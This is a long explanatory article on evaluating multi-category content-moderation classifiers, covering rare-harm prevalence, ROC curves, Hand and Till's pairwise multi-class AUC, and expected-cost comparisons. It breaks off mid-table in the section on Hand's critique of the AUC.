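# Evaluating multi-category harmful-content classifiers: pairwise AUC, unequal error costs and rare categories

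## Harm classifiers, their errors and the ROC curve

A content-moderation classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text or an image belongs to one or more categories of harmful content, such as harassment, self-harm or graphic violence. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and comments, and companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Depending on the result, the operator may delete the item, send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone. Every classifier makes mistakes, so anyone choosing between two of them has to summarize a very large number of right and wrong decisions. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

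### What a classifier returns

OpenAI's omni-moderation model, which the company offers free to software developers, makes a convenient example because its categories are public. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists 13 of them, here in shortened wording:

| Category | What it covers | Input |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | harassing language towards any target | text |
| harassment/threatening | harassment that also includes violence or serious harm | text |
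| hate | hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste | text |
| hate/threatening | hate that also includes violence or serious harm towards the group | text |
| illicit | advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as how to shoplift | text |
| illicit/violent | the same, with references to violence or to getting a weapon | text |
| self-harm | promotion, encouragement or depiction of self-harm | text, images |
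| self-harm/intent | a speaker's statement that they are harming themselves or intend to | text, images |
| self-harm/instructions | encouragement to self-harm, or instructions for it | text, images |
| sexual | content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | text, images |
| sexual/minors | sexual content that includes someone under 18 | text |
| violence | death, violence or physical injury | text, images |
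| violence/graphic | the same in graphic detail | text, images |

For each input, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for every category, plus one overall flag. In the guide's example, the model flags a frame from a war film for violence, where it scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38. The score at which a category's flag changes from "no" to "yes" is called the threshold.

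Neither the guide nor OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the thresholds. The 2026 document reports a measure of quality for each category but no error rates at the thresholds in use. A user in a developer-forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, wrote that the thresholds are not 0.50 and guessed that OpenAI tunes them by hand. Developers can ignore the built-in flags and set their own thresholds on the scores. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that these policies may need recalibration when it upgrades the model.

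Evaluators can grade a classifier on how well its scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, and separately on the decisions that follow from a chosen threshold.

### One label or several

In a multi-class task, every item has exactly one label, such as harassment, self-harm or safe. In a multi-label task, an item may have several labels or none. OpenAI's 13 categories form a multi-label task, partly by construction, since anything that counts as threatening harassment also counts as harassment. In the war-film example, the two violence scores alone add up to 1.24, which could not happen if the scores were probabilities of mutually exclusive classes.

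Harm categories overlap substantially in practice. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier OpenAI moderation model with eight categories and a separate output unit for each. The team used the model's own scores to help pick one batch of messages for labelling. In that batch, about 40% of the messages carried at least one harmful label, but the shares of the eight categories add up to about 54% because some messages carried more than one.

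The best-known way to extend the ROC curve to many categories, which David Hand and Robert Till proposed in 2001, assumes that each item has only one label.

### How rare the positives are

For each category, a positive is an item that truly belongs to it, and every other item is a negative. A threatening message with nothing about self-harm in it is a negative for self-harm, however severe the threat. Prevalence is the share of real traffic that is positive.

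Most harm categories are rare. Among user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. They also labelled a random sample of messages from production traffic as a baseline for a labelling experiment. Of these messages, 0.55% were harassment, 0.09% self-harm and 0.03% threatening hate. Sexual content was the most common harm, at 1.49%, and 96.57% of the messages were safe.

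The two self-harm figures differ by a factor of two, and the two for threatening hate by nearly as much, but these gaps mean little because the counts are so small. The random sample came in three rounds of about 2,000 messages each, so 0.09% is around five messages and 0.03% is around two. One more or one fewer threatening message would have changed the 0.03% figure by half. A random sample of that size can barely measure how common the rarest category is, and it provides only about two examples for testing a classifier on that category.

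Markov and colleagues first released their paper in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but newer numbers are similar in size. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Meta reported in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content.

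Other recent figures are less direct evidence of rarity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy, but this covers the model's writing rather than users', and an automatic grader does the labelling. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched users' messages to chatbots with word lists, which matched threats in 0.023% of messages and hate in 0.010%. Word lists also produce false alarms and misses. Switching off a rule meant to screen out pasted fiction and code raised the figure for threats to 0.031%.

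Prevalence is an estimate, and even with careful human labelling, a change in labelling practice can shift it by half. Measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work, which altered the labels.

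### A million messages

The calculations from here on use one example, scaled up from the random sample of Markov and colleagues. Out of 1,000,000 messages, 5,500 are harassment, 900 are self-harm, 300 are threatening hate and 993,300 are safe. The example leaves out sexual content, violence and non-threatening hate, which also occur in real traffic. It also gives every message exactly one label, although a real message can have several.

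Take a classifier, A, whose job is to find the self-harm messages. At its chosen threshold it flags 90% of the positives and 1% of the negatives. A confusion matrix sorts its decisions by what each message was and what the classifier did with it:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 810 true positives | 90 false negatives | 900 |
| Everything else | 9,991 false positives | 989,109 true negatives | 999,100 |

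This table gives three rates with different denominators. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that the classifier flags (810 out of 900, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags (9,991 out of 999,100, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are true positives (810 out of 10,801, or 7.5%). Even with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, more than twelve of every thirteen messages in the review queue have nothing to do with self-harm, because 1% of 999,100 is much more than 90% of 900. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical comparison. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

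Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is useless here. Classifier A is right 98.99% of the time, but a program that never flags anything is right 99.91% of the time while missing every harmful case. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labellers, because agreement between labeller and auditor could be arbitrarily high when nearly everything was safe.

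Published error rates for real systems are often much worse than classifier A's. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, two models built specifically for moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items, so their true-positive rates were 65.5% and 49.8%. In one of the benchmark's examples, the general-purpose model OLMo-2-7B failed to flag a sentence that contains no slur but says disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. In another, someone's harmless remark about themselves was flagged. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) tested a large language model as a filter on 2,000 hand-labelled conversations from the game platform. Its recall was 71.43% and its precision 31.39%, so it missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations, and about two in three of its flags were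 wrong.

The choice of denominator also changes how a company's record looks. According to Meta, it mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Meta also put the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at around 91% in mid-2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was wrong. The figures cover different periods, but they are compatible because the first is a share of all content, which makes it close to a false-positive rate, while the second is a share of enforcement actions.

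### The ROC curve and the area under it

Classifier A's 90% and 1% apply at one threshold. With a lower threshold, it would catch more self-harm but also flag more of everything else, and with a higher one it would do less of both. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It runs from the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The operating point is the point on the curve for the threshold in use. Random scoring would give a diagonal line, and a perfect classifier's curve would go straight up the left side and then along the top.

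The area under the curve, AUC, is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for the perfect classifier. It also has a direct meaning: it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. In symbols, writing $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the two scores,

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

A small example shows why the area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negatives score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes twelve positive-negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores higher than all four negatives, and the other two positives each score higher than three. The positive therefore has the higher score in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

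Lowering the threshold past one item at a time traces the curve. Each positive moves the curve up by a third, and each negative moves it right by a quarter. The curve goes up one step (0.9), right one step (0.7), up two steps (0.6 and 0.4), then right three steps for the remaining negatives. The area under it is ¼ × ⅓ + ¾ × 1, which is again 10/12. Each ¼-by-⅓ rectangle under the curve represents one pair that the classifier ranks correctly.

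The AUC therefore has two properties that most of the later argument relies on. First, it depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would not change it. Second, it does not depend on prevalence. If each negative in the toy case is replaced by a thousand copies, the AUC is still 10/12. At a threshold of 0.4, however, the same change lowers precision from 75% to 0.3%, because there are still three true positives but the one false positive becomes a thousand.

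### What the errors cost

Neither the ROC curve nor the area under it accounts for how bad each error is. A misclassification cost is a number that someone assigns to an error, in money, harm or reviewers' time. The cost ratio is the cost of missing a harmful item divided by the cost of flagging a safe one, so a ratio of 10 means one missed self-harm message is as bad as ten false alarms. The ratio can differ between categories, since a platform may well think that missing a suicidal message is far worse than missing an insult.

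A second classifier, B, catches only 70% of the self-harm messages at its threshold but flags just 0.1% of the rest. On the same million messages, B produces 270 misses and 999 false alarms, compared with A's 90 misses and 9,991 false alarms. B's precision is about 39%, five times A's. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs *r*, A's errors cost 90*r* + 9,991 and B's cost 270*r* + 999. These totals are equal when *r* is about 50, so A is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 50 times as much as a false alarm.

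AUC may not help in this case. Both operating points could lie on a single ROC curve, in which case A and B would be the same classifier at two thresholds and so would have the same AUC.

Two classifiers can be compared in several ways when positives are rare and errors differ in cost. Hand and Till compute the AUC for every pair of categories and take the plain average, which they call M. This gives a rare category as much weight as a common one and doesn't require anyone to state a cost or a prevalence. Another approach is to state the costs, add up the cost of each classifier's errors at the threshold it will use, and choose the classifier with the lower total. A third is to measure precision at the prevalence of real traffic, either at a fixed recall or over the whole range of thresholds (the area under the precision-recall curve, AUPRC), because precision is the share of flagged messages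 that deserved a flag.

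## The case for averaging AUC over pairs of categories

To choose between classifiers A and B, an evaluator needed two facts from outside the classifiers: how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and how common self-harm is. The argument for M is that evaluators usually cannot get the first fact and should not let the second affect the grade. Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, start from the expected loss of a classifier that separates two classes, 0 and 1:

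$$L = \pi_0 p_0 k_0 + \pi_1 p_1 k_1$$

Here π is the share of items that belong to a class, p is the chance that the classifier gets such an item wrong, and k is the cost of that error. Hand and Till agree that anyone who knows both costs can minimise L, but their measure is for people who don't know them.

### Why leave out costs and prevalence

A classifier with two classes can make two kinds of mistake, so it needs two costs. With c categories, there are c(c − 1) kinds of mistake, and each needs its own cost. The million-message example has four categories (harassment, self-harm, threatening hate and safe), so there are 12 kinds. OpenAI's 13 categories plus "safe" would give 182 if every message had exactly one label.

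Even a few of these costs are hard to set. A classifier that mistakes threatening hate for harassment may only send the message to the wrong reviewer. Mistaking it for safe content is clearly worse because the threat stays online, but it is hard to say whether it is five times worse or five hundred. It is even harder to compare either error with a third, such as treating a self-harm message as harassment and sending a warning to someone who needed help. Hand and Till consider realistic costs "extremely difficult, and usually impossible" to provide when there are more than two classes.

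Evaluators who cannot state the costs of different errors often report accuracy, the proportion of cases classified correctly. Hand and Till argue that this also sets the costs, by treating them all as equal, and that equal costs are rarely right. In moderation, equal costs would make missing a suicidal message exactly as bad as one unnecessary review.

Prevalence enters L multiplied by cost, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. At a prevalence of 0.09%, A was the better choice only if a miss cost more than about 50 times as much as a false alarm. On a platform where self-harm is twice as common, that figure falls to about 25. If a miss costs 30 times as much as a false alarm, the first platform should choose B and the second should choose A, although the classifiers are the same. Hand and Till want to measure how well the classifier itself separates the classes, so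 they leave out costs and prevalence, which they treat as facts about its use.

### Computing AUC from ranks

The AUC meets this requirement for two classes. Hand and Till recommend computing it from the ranks of the scores rather than by counting pairs or adding up rectangles under the curve.

Take the $n_0$ items of category i and the $n_1$ items of category j, and rank them all together from the lowest score to the highest. Let $R_m$ be the rank of the m-th lowest item from category i. There are $R_m - 1$ items below it, of which $m - 1$ come from its own category, so the other $R_m - m$ come from category j. Those are the pairs in which this item correctly has the higher score. Adding them up over all the items of category i gives $S - n_0(n_0+1)/2$, where S is the sum of that category's ranks. Dividing by the total number of pairs gives the AUC:

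$$A = \frac{S - n_0(n_0+1)/2}{n_0 n_1}$$

In the earlier toy case, category i's items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and category j's score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the joint ranking, 0.4 is fourth, 0.6 is fifth and 0.9 is seventh, so S = 16. Subtracting 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 leaves the same 10 correctly ordered pairs out of 12 as before, so A = 0.833. If two items tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, which counts the pair as half.

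Statisticians know this quantity from the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Hand and Till prefer it to measuring the area under a drawn curve because people often smooth the curve first, and smoothing by taking several points at a time typically makes the area too small.

### From two categories to many

With two categories, an item's two scores add up to 1, so ranking items by one score is the same as ranking them in reverse by the other. With three or more, each pair of categories has two AUCs, one for each category's score. Hand and Till define A(i|j) as the chance that a random member of category j gets a lower score *for category i* than a random member of i does. A(j|i) swaps the two categories and uses the scores for category j. The two AUCs can differ because a classifier can move probability from i to a third category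 without changing the score for j.

A set of lecture slides, Introduction to Machine Learning's *Multi-Class AUC*, has a small example with three numbered classes and six items. Here it is with moderation labels in place of the numbers:

| True category | Harassment score | Self-harm score | Safe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| harassment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| self-harm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
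| self-harm | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| safe | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| safe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The comparison of harassment with safe excludes the two self-harm messages. On the safe score, both safe messages (0.3 and 0.8) rank above both harassment messages (0.1 and 0.2), so A(safe|harassment) = 1. On the harassment score, one safe message (0.6) ranks above the harassment message at 0.5. Only three of the four pairs are in the right order, so A(harassment|safe) = 0.75.

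Neither direction has a better claim to be the AUC of the pair, since the numbering of the classes is arbitrary. Hand and Till therefore take the average, A(i,j) = [A(i|j) + A(j|i)]/2, which is 0.875 here. M is the plain average of this quantity over all pairs of categories:

$$M = \frac{2}{c(c-1)} \sum_{i<j} A(i,j)$$

In the example, the classifier separates the other two pairs of categories perfectly in both directions, so M = (0.875 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.958.

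Hand and Till compared categories two at a time rather than assigning each item to its highest-scoring category and measuring the proportion correct, because picking the top category requires assumptions about prevalence and, implicitly, costs. Pairwise comparison can also reveal strengths that an overall error rate hides. Hand and Till's example is a medical classifier that often names the wrong disease but reliably finds the right group of diseases. Similarly, a moderation classifier that confuses harassment with hate but separates both from safe messages would be useful, and the pairwise values behind M would show that separation.

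### The algorithm and its running time

A program can compute M in four steps:

1. Pick a pair of categories, i and j, and keep only the test items that belong to one of them.
2. Sort these items by their score for i, add up the ranks of the i items and apply the rank formula. This gives A(i|j).
3. Sort the same items by their score for j and do the same for the j items. This gives A(j|i). Average the two.
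4. Repeat for every pair, then average over the pairs.

Each item appears in c − 1 pairs of categories, and each pair requires two sorts, so the program sorts 2(c − 1)N entries for N test items. The running time grows roughly as cN log N. For the million messages and four categories, the program sorts six million entries, which takes an ordinary laptop seconds. Comparing every pair of messages directly would take about 13 billion comparisons.

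Pairwise averaging prevailed over a more literal extension of AUC partly because it takes less computation. With more than two classes, the natural counterpart of the ROC curve is a surface in a higher-dimensional space, and that of the AUC is the volume under the surface. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Multiclass AUC*, cite a running time for this volume that includes the term N^⌊c/2⌋, where N is the number of items and c is the number of categories. With 14 categories and only 1,000 test items, that term is 10²¹.

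### What M ignores

M doesn't require a threshold or error costs, and its true value doesn't depend on the sizes of the categories. In the four-category example there are six pairs of categories, and each counts for one sixth of M. Comparing self-harm with threatening hate involves 900 × 300 = 270,000 pairs of messages, while comparing harassment with safe messages involves almost 5.5 billion, but the two comparisons have equal weight. If harassment became ten times as common, the true value of M would stay the same, provided the new harassment resembled the old. Category size does affect how precisely M can be estimated, because an AUC based on only two threatening messages is very imprecise.

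Averaging AUC over pairs of categories has an advantage over one-versus-rest AUC, where common categories dominate "the rest". In a three-class example from Yang and colleagues, the one-versus-rest average is higher for a classifier whose score for the most common class cannot separate that class from the rarest. The pairwise average, M, is higher for the alternative classifier, at 0.967 versus 0.917.

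M is also unaffected by monotonic rescaling, meaning any change to the scores that keeps their order. Since each A(i|j) uses only the scores for one category, an evaluator can rescale each category separately without changing M. Halving all the harassment scores in the table of six messages changes the second message's top category from harassment to self-harm, which reduces the number of correct labels but leaves M at 0.958. Hand and Till point out that M therefore works for any scores that indicate strength of membership, whether or not they are probabilities. This makes M suitable for moderation services whose customers set their own thresholds, but an evaluator cannot use it to detect scores that are all far too low.

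Random scores give an M of 0.5 for any number of categories, whereas random guessing among c equally common categories gets 1/c of the labels right, a baseline that falls as c grows. Even so, M is not comparable between classifiers with different sets of categories. Hand and Till show this with an artificial case in which the classes lie along a line, each with normally distributed scores and the same distance from its neighbour. When that distance is one standard deviation, their formulas give an M of 0.76 for two classes and 0.88 for five, while the proportion correct falls from 0.69 to 0.51. M rises because the extra classes add pairs that are far apart and easy to separate. A moderation team could similarly raise its M by adding an easily recognised category to its policy, without classifying any of the existing categories better.

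Hand and Till acknowledge that the AUC ignores the threshold, so it cannot show when two classifiers' ROC curves cross and each is better at some thresholds. They wrote in 2001 that no single number is a perfect measure for comparing classifiers. They also prove that, for two classes, the AUC is a linear function of the average proportion correct when the threshold is picked at random from the scores of the whole population. No moderation team picks its threshold that way, and Hand later criticised the AUC for the way it averages over thresholds.

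### The test on eight data sets

Hand and Till tried M on eight data sets with between two and ten classes. They used three standard classifiers: logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour rule based on the nine most similar items, and a decision tree. They trained each classifier on about half of each data set, tested it on the rest, and ranked the three by M and by proportion correct.

| Data set | Classes | Best to worst by M | Best to worst by proportion correct |
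|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | logistic, neighbour, tree | logistic, tree, neighbour |
| Teaching assistants | 3 | logistic, neighbour, tree | the same |
| Iris plants | 3 | logistic, neighbour, tree | logistic, then a tie |
| Cars | 4 | neighbour, tree, logistic | logistic, neighbour, tree |
| Pen-written digits | 5 | neighbour, logistic, tree | the same |
| Glass | 5 | tree, logistic, neighbour | the same |
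| Scanned digits | 7 | logistic, neighbour, tree | neighbour, logistic, tree |
| Chromosomes | 10 | logistic, neighbour, tree | neighbour, logistic, tree |

Proportion correct and M ranked the classifiers differently on four of the eight data sets, or five if the tie on the iris data counts as a difference. On three of them (cars, scanned digits and chromosomes), the two measures ranked different classifiers first. The conflict was sharpest on the cars data, where logistic regression came first by proportion correct and last by M.

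The result shows that the choice of measure can change which classifier ranks first, even on ordinary data, but it gives no reason to trust M's ranking over the other measure's. Hand and Till did not know the true error costs for any of these problems, so they could not check which top-ranked classifier would have done less harm. They say that M's merits are "intrinsic" and do not depend on how it compares with other measures. They also used a single split of each data set and reported no margins of error for the rankings, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

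The breast cancer data have only two classes, so the disagreement there comes from the ordinary AUC, not from averaging over pairs. Hand and Till also calculated a pairwise version of proportion correct to see how much of the difference was due to pairing. M disagreed with that version on four data sets as well, again not counting a tie, so pairing alone does not explain the reversals.

For moderation, the main weakness of the test is that Hand and Till compared M with proportion correct. They had already rejected that measure because it treats all errors as equally costly, and nobody defends it for very rare harms. They did not compare M with precision, or with expected cost under plausible cost ratios.

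### Why it suits moderation teams

Moderation test sets almost never have the same mix as real traffic. At the 0.03% prevalence that Markov and colleagues found for threatening hate, a team would have to label about 330,000 random messages to get 100 positives. Teams therefore build enriched test sets, in which positives are more common than in real traffic.

Enrichment greatly increases precision. Suppose a team tests classifier A on 900 self-harm messages and 900 others. The classifier produces 810 true positives and 9 false positives, so its precision is 98.9%, compared with 7.5% on the million messages of real traffic. AUC and M each have the same expected value on both sets, so a team can calculate them from enriched data without first estimating how rare each harm is.

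That holds only if the team samples at random within each category. Markov and colleagues instead used the model's own scores to help choose one batch. Safe messages picked because they look suspicious are harder to classify than ordinary safe messages, so including them in a test set would lower the AUC. M doesn't correct for this selection, although it does correct for the number of items in each category.

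The argument is strongest for a company that supplies a classifier to others. The developers who use OpenAI's moderation model might run a children's game, a forum for crime novelists or a helpline. These services have different amounts of each harm and would assign different costs to the same error, so no single expected cost or precision is right for all of them. OpenAI could publish M, or better, the table of pairwise AUCs that M averages, and let each developer apply its own costs and prevalence.

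### Standard software

In Python, scikit-learn's `roc_auc_score` calculates M with the settings `multi_class='ovo'` (one-versus-one) and `average='macro'`. The documentation describes this combination as insensitive to class imbalance. Using `average='weighted'` instead makes the score depend on class sizes, because it gives common categories more weight.

In R, pROC's *Multi-class AUC* function follows Hand and Till's definition but has no confidence intervals or tests for comparing classifiers. Its documentation warns that it is much less tested than the rest of the package. It is safer to give the function a separate column of scores for each category, because with only one column pROC by default chooses the direction of each comparison from the data, which tends to push the AUC above 0.5 even when the scores are useless. Another R package, mlr3, lists M as "AU1U" alongside four other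 multi-class AUCs, including a later pairwise variant called AUCμ.

Many moderation classifiers do not fit these functions. For multi-class data, scikit-learn expects one label per item and scores that add up to 1, and OpenAI's moderation model meets neither condition. The scores are a minor obstacle, because M depends only on their order and a short script can replace the library function. Overlapping labels are harder to handle, because Hand and Till's definition has no rule for a message that belongs to both categories being compared, such as harassment and self-harm. The evaluator has to drop such messages, assign each to its most serious category or count them twice, and each choice can give a different M.

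For multi-label data, scikit-learn calculates an AUC for each label by comparing the items that have the label with all the items that lack it, then averages over the labels. This average is also a "macro AUC", but it is a different measure from M.

### Few published uses in moderation

Published evaluations of toxicity, hate-speech and guardrail classifiers rarely, if ever, report M by name. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), which covers hate speech in English, found that researchers most often use AUC and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and that no metric is universally accepted. It uses AUC to mean an average over labels (one-versus-rest averaging), as in a well-known competition on toxic Wikipedia comments. The competition's six labels, which include "toxic", "threat" and "insult", can all apply to one comment,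 so M would have needed changes to fit its data.

Some of the 28 datasets in the survey would suit M because they give each post exactly one label. One of them, *HateXplain* (2020), labels each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Its benchmark includes an AUC for telling the three classes apart, but it is unclear from the description of the metrics whether this is an average over pairs or over single classes.

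The same ambiguity affects neighbouring fields. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), a paper on detecting text written by language models, defines its four-class "Macro-AUROC" as one-versus-rest. *A Language-Guided Multimodal Foundation Model for Zero-Shot and Multi-Task Brain Signal Analysis* (2026) uses the pairwise average, M, and gives the formula. M is therefore in current use, but "macro AUC" in a moderation paper may not mean M.

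*Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey of abuse detection, warns that the ordinary AUC may hide poor performance on abusive posts when harmless ones vastly outnumber them, and suggests measures based on precision and recall instead. The same objection applies to M, since it is an average of AUCs.

The metrics most similar to M in published moderation research compare identity groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) treats toxicity as the only harm and splits comments by whether they mention a particular group. One of its metrics is the AUC for harmless comments that mention the group against toxic comments that don't. A low value means the classifier tends to give higher toxicity scores to harmless remarks about, say, gay people than to real abuse. The paper restricts each AUC to chosen subsets for much the same reason that Yang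 and colleagues prefer M. Ranking errors that involve a small group would barely change an AUC calculated over all comments.

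## The case for measuring expected cost

Hand and Till left error costs out of M because evaluators rarely know them. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that anyone who uses the AUC still makes an assumption about costs. The AUC averages over thresholds, and each threshold is best for some cost ratio, so the average gives some cost ratios more weight than others. The case for expected cost is that evaluators should choose those weights themselves, by naming one cost ratio or giving a range of plausible ones.

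### The expected loss of a yes-or-no decision

For one category, let π₁ be its prevalence and π₀ = 1 − π₁ the share of negatives. A false positive costs $c_{FP}$ and a miss costs $c_{FN}$. With FPR and TPR for the false-positive and true-positive rates, the average loss per message is

$$L = \pi_0\, c_{FP}\,\text{FPR} + \pi_1\, c_{FN}\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

This is Hand and Till's starting formula, applied to the two moderation errors. A team can measure both error rates on an enriched test set and then insert the real prevalence.

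The costs also determine the best threshold. Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)$c_{FP}$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p$c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when p is above

$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

At a cost ratio of 1, the threshold is 0.5. At a cost ratio of 100, it is 1/101, or about 0.01, so the operator should flag a message even if it is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Prevalence does not appear in the threshold formula because the predicted probability p already reflects it. The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 20% of the messages that score 0.2 are harmful.

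Elkan also warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines. In a well-known data set on bank loans, the cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. It is easy to make the same mistake in moderation by forgetting that reviewers also spend time on correctly flagged messages. If a review costs 1 and an unflagged threat does harm worth 101, a miss costs only 100 more than a correct flag, so the cost ratio is 100. Flores, Schiff and colleagues count costs this way in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025).

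### Equal-cost lines on the ROC plot

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to read expected cost off a ROC plot. Moving to the right on the plot adds false positives, and moving up removes misses. The two effects cancel out along any line with slope

$$\frac{\pi_0\, c_{FP}}{\pi_1\, c_{FN}}$$

All operating points on such a line have the same expected cost, and lines closer to the top left have lower costs. The best threshold is therefore at the point where the ROC curve touches the lowest-cost line it reaches.

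For rare harms these lines are very steep. In the example of a million messages, 300 are threatening hate and 999,700 are not, or about 3,332 negatives per positive. Dividing by a cost ratio of 100 gives a slope of about 33, so each extra percentage point of false-positive rate is worthwhile only if it raises recall by at least 33 points. Few classifiers achieve that except at the far left of the plot, where they flag very little.

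### Two classifiers whose curves cross

Suppose classifiers A and B also score messages for threatening hate, and their ROC curves for this category consist of straight line segments. A's curve goes from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.95) and then to (1, 1), and its AUC is 0.925. B's curve goes from (0, 0) to (0.001, 0.60) and then to (1, 1), and its AUC is 0.80.

On a curve made of straight lines, one of the corners always has the lowest cost. Each classifier therefore has three options worth considering: flag nothing, flag everything, or use the corner in the middle. At its middle corner, A catches 285 of the 300 threats but also flags 99,970 other messages. B catches 180 threats and flags about 1,000 other messages. If a false alarm costs 1, the lowest total costs are:

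| Cost ratio | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 13,000 |
| 500 | 107,000 | 61,000 |
| 943 | 114,000 | 114,000 |
| 5,000 | 175,000 | 601,000 |

At a cost ratio of 100, A does best by flagging nothing and missing all 300 threats, because its middle corner would cost more, about 101,000. A is then no better than having no classifier, despite its much higher AUC, while B removes more than half of the cost. A is better than B only above a cost ratio of about 943.

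Provost and Fawcett's method finds such ranges by drawing the outer boundary (the convex hull) around all the curves together. Here the boundary passes through both middle corners, so each classifier is best under some conditions:

| Cost ratio | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| below about 5.6 | flag nothing |
| 5.6 to 943 | B |
| 943 to about 60,000 | A |
| above about 60,000 | flag everything |

An evaluator who knows none of the costs can still discard any classifier whose curve never reaches the boundary. Provost and Fawcett suggest keeping all the others and switching between them as conditions change. The ranges again depend on prevalence. If threatening hate were ten times as common, A would overtake B at a ratio of about 94.

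The two ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 6.6%. B's curve is higher below that rate, and A's is higher above it. A's entire lead in AUC therefore comes from thresholds at which it would flag at least 66,000 of every million harmless messages. Hand says that curves often cross in practice because people usually compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites an earlier study of ten standard data sets, only one of which had a single classifier that was best at every threshold.

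### Hand's argument against the AUC

Evaluators had long known that the AUC could mislead when curves cross. Hand's 2009 argument is more general:

1. Scale the two costs so that they add up to 1, and let c be the cost of a false positive. A cost ratio of r then corresponds to c = 1/(1 + r).
2. Assume that the operator will choose the threshold T that minimises the loss for the true value of c.
3. If nobody knows c yet, average this minimum loss over a distribution of plausible values, w(c).
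4. Each c has its own best threshold, so a distribution over costs implies a distribution over thresholds, and vice versa. The conversion depends on the classifier, because T is the best threshold when c equals the share of positives among messages that score exactly T.
5. Let the thresholds follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores over all messages. The average minimum loss is then 2π₀π₁(1 − AUC).

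The last step takes only a little algebra. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the score densities of positives and negatives, and $f = \pi_0 f_0 + \pi_1 f_1$ the density of all scores. Step 4 gives $c = \pi_1 f_1/f$ and $1-c = \pi_0 f_0/f$. Substituting these into the loss and averaging over $f$ gives

$$\pi_0\pi_1\left[\int f_1(T)\,\text{FPR}(T)\,dT + \int f_0(T)\,(1-\text{TPR}(T))\,dT\right]$$

Each integral is the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive, which is 1 − AUC.

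Ranking classifiers by AUC therefore amounts to ranking them by average minimum loss, with a different cost distribution for each classifier. Hand calls this nonsensical, since the harm from a missed threat doesn't depend on which classifier missed it. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling whoever has the larger number taller.

The implied costs for A and B are easy to work out. All thresholds along a straight stretch of the curve are best at the same cost ratio, and that ratio's weight is the share of messages that score in the stretch. For A, 90% of the weight is on a cost ratio of about 60,000 and the rest is on about 350. For B, 99.9% is on about 8,300. The next table gives each classifier's average minimum loss per million messages under both sets of costs, scaled as in step 1:

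| | With A's implied costs | With B's implied costs |
|---|---|---|
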